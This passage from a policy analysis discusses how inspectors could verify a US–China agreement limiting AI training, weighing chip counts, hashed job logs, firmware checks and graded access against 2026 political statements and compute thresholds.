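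The paper also discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that inspectors can check. For instance, inspectors can't directly test a promise to avoid dangerous AI development, but they could test a claim that no job on 50 named racks changed a model's parameters in October. Such a narrow claim also limits what inspectors need to see, because messages between researchers or records from other racks have little bearing on it.

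Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. They present the paper as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious agreements. The paper is evidence that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

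### What governments and developers said in 2026

Political interest in slowing AI grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message. The request could cover inspection equipment, but the statement doesn't mention inspectors or what they should see.

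Amodei (2026) went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and proposed including them in AI legislation.

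Access for these evaluators is the closest thing to whole-lab inspection that now exists. A leading company can apparently let outsiders see a great deal of its work, at least when it agrees to. But rival governments don't send these evaluators, and the company loses much less if an evaluator learns only what a new employee would. Amodei also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it coordinates with China. His support for access therefore doesn't extend to the halt that the MIRI draft would verify.

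The US government has preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This preference would make it difficult for the administration to promise China inspections that it won't impose domestically.

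Talks between the US and China have covered easier subjects. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the discussion on AI safety as one of the main results of the May summit in Beijing, but warns that it is vulnerable to concerns over access and verification. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed setting up a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those talks did not cover export controls on chips.

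Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence as the MIRI draft defines it.

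The next exchange was due by November. On November 10, Bessent said that the upcoming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. They would be describing their methods to each other, which is far less intrusive than letting an inspector confirm that a company follows them.

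Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Compliance with that principle would be very hard to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in sensitive mobile devices such as weapons.

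Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into its AI data centers, even to count chips. The closest American statement is a general warning from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Kratsios would presumably object to a permanent inspectorate. Xi's remarks are friendlier to an agreement, but China could support coordination and still refuse foreign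 inspectors.

Better inspection might change some of these positions. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate how hard it is to know whether a rival will keep its word. Inspectors who could reliably detect Chinese training would remove that reason for hesitation, though others might remain.

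### What each side could give up first

The United States could most easily begin with hardware at commercial data centers. Outsiders already estimate how many chips its large companies own, so an exact count would reveal fairly little. American companies would lose more by disclosing records and code because they are ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A Chinese inspector who read an American developer's training code could shorten that time considerably.

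China might prefer the opposite order, because its companies might learn more from American records than they revealed in their own, while serial numbers could expose restricted Nvidia chips and the routes they took into China. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American inspectors counting chips were also looking for smugglers, and recent events make this worry more serious. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that major disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

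A treaty could give Chinese officials less reason to hide smuggled chips by granting an amnesty for chips that a state declares by a certain date. The inspectorate could also keep serial numbers confidential and tell other states only whether the count was right. Washington would have to give up a good source of evidence about smuggling, and some lawmakers would strongly oppose that. In return, it would learn where many chips were.

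Both sides could also give inspectors cryptographic hashes of their job logs before agreeing to let anyone read them. This is probably the best early concession on software, because the hashes reveal almost nothing, keep operators from rewriting old logs without risking detection, and become more valuable as the history grows. It would work only if operators also had to keep the logs.

Private ownership makes concessions on access harder for the United States, because the government would need laws or contracts to bind chip owners, cloud providers and their customers. Beijing can presumably direct Chinese companies more easily. But American officials might trust those companies' records less, because Beijing could also order the companies to falsify them. The officials might want independent meters or reruns of jobs in China before accepting ordinary logs.

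Military sites will probably be the last that states open to inspectors, but a treaty couldn't leave many of their chips uninspected. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, every 130 uninspected H100-equivalents could complete one banned training run each quarter. An exempt military facility with 10,000 could complete about 77 runs a quarter. States might accept automated meters at these sites, or network links too slow for racks to train a model together. A state that refused both would have to keep its exempt facilities very small or switch the chips off.

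Reciprocal rules can also affect countries unequally. Suppose one country has 100 large facilities, the other has 25, and each must accept visits to 20 different sites a year. Inspectors would see 80% of the smaller country's facilities but 20% of the larger one's. If they instead visited the same share of sites in each country, the larger country would have to open four times as many. Negotiators would have to choose between equal exposure and equal assurance that the other side is complying. A treaty meant to detect cheating should probably favor equal assurance.

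### A graded arrangement

Under one possible compromise, inspectors would check hardware at every declared facility, records at large ones, and firmware and code only where they had reason for suspicion. Most operators would then never have to show their code. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* offers some support for starting small. It recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. Scher and colleagues also propose adopting their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Both proposals widen access over time, while the compromise would also vary it from site to site.

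The definition of a large facility is the most important detail, because hardware counts are enough only where the chips couldn't finish a banned run between updates of the register. The table shows the size at which a facility could finish one under different training limits, assuming 90 days between updates and 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak. It also shows how much unexplained chip-time could hide one banned run at the example facility, which has 10,000 H100-equivalents.

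| Training limit | Largest site that a chip count can clear | Unexplained chip-time that could hide a run at the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | About 130 H100-equivalents | 1.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,300 | 13% |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 13,000 | A run would not fit |

Under the MIRI draft's limit, operators would have to provide records at sites that few people would call large, and inspectors would have to investigate very small gaps in those records. Broken machines and lost logs could easily leave more than 1.3% of chip-time unexplained, so an honest operator might face questions about its code every quarter. A limit ten times higher would leave much more room for ordinary faults. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could clear the example facility for the quarter by counting its chips, if it wasn't sharing a run with other sites or continuing one from an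 earlier quarter.

States could therefore accept less intrusive inspections if they allowed larger training runs, but this would also allow more capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so even a limit of 10^25 would let states train new models at that scale. Better algorithms would make those models more capable than the originals. They also cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for two years, the treaty's limits would have to fall by a factor of nine to stay equally strict, which would lower the threshold for inspecting records from 130 H100-equivalents to about 14.

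Inspectors also shouldn't wait for suspicion before checking firmware, because if altered firmware has been sending false readings, they may never see anything suspicious. Checking firmware fingerprints reveals very little confidential information, so inspectors could do it at every site as part of the hardware inspection. They could review the source code once for each chip model and firmware release, in a place the chip maker agreed to, instead of demanding it from an operator under investigation.

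The treaty would also have to define in advance what counts as suspicion. When violations are rare, inspectors who opened the code after one alarm would mostly be examining honest companies. A second, independent test would rule out most of these false alarms. Inspectors could respond to a first alarm by reading more records, and to a second by rerunning a sample of the work in a sealed environment. They would ask to read code themselves only if the rerun failed or couldn't settle the question.

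Automatic steps would also prevent a veto from blocking the process. Once the evidence passed an agreed threshold, the inspected state could either allow the next check or switch off the affected chips. Switching them off would let it protect an especially valuable secret by giving up some computing, but wouldn't resolve suspicions about a run that had already finished.

### Objections from both directions

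People who favor wider access could object that this arrangement reacts too slowly. The example facility can finish a banned run in as little as 28 hours, and each extra step gives an operator more time to move the model and prepare its staff for questions. Fingerprints of the logs would limit later changes to them but wouldn't recover a model that had been moved. Critics could also point out that most banned research would never produce an unusual chip count or a gap in the records, so inspectors who wait for signs like these might miss the work that whole-lab inspection is best at finding.

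This objection becomes more serious as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would need controls on inference once models could automate much of AI development. By July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, inspectors would need to know what the largest internal inference jobs were for, even if every declared job had run as described. A graded treaty could require leading developers to disclose this without giving inspectors every company message.

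People who favor narrower access would worry more about the later steps. A rival could raise weak suspicions to see a promising method, and automatic triggers could make this easier because even a modest fault might start an investigation. Inspectors might also gradually treat exceptional access as routine. Limits on the number of code reviews and penalties for unfounded requests would reduce the risk, but they would also make inspectors hesitate over ambiguous evidence, which is often the only evidence of a small violation.

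Narrow access also appeals to governments that distrust international bodies, since counting chips sounds much less like the "global governance" that Kratsios rejects. But with narrow access, a low training limit would require large sites to switch off most of their chips. A government that wants to protect its companies from foreign interference might find sharing a few carefully limited records easier to defend at home than leaving data centers idle.
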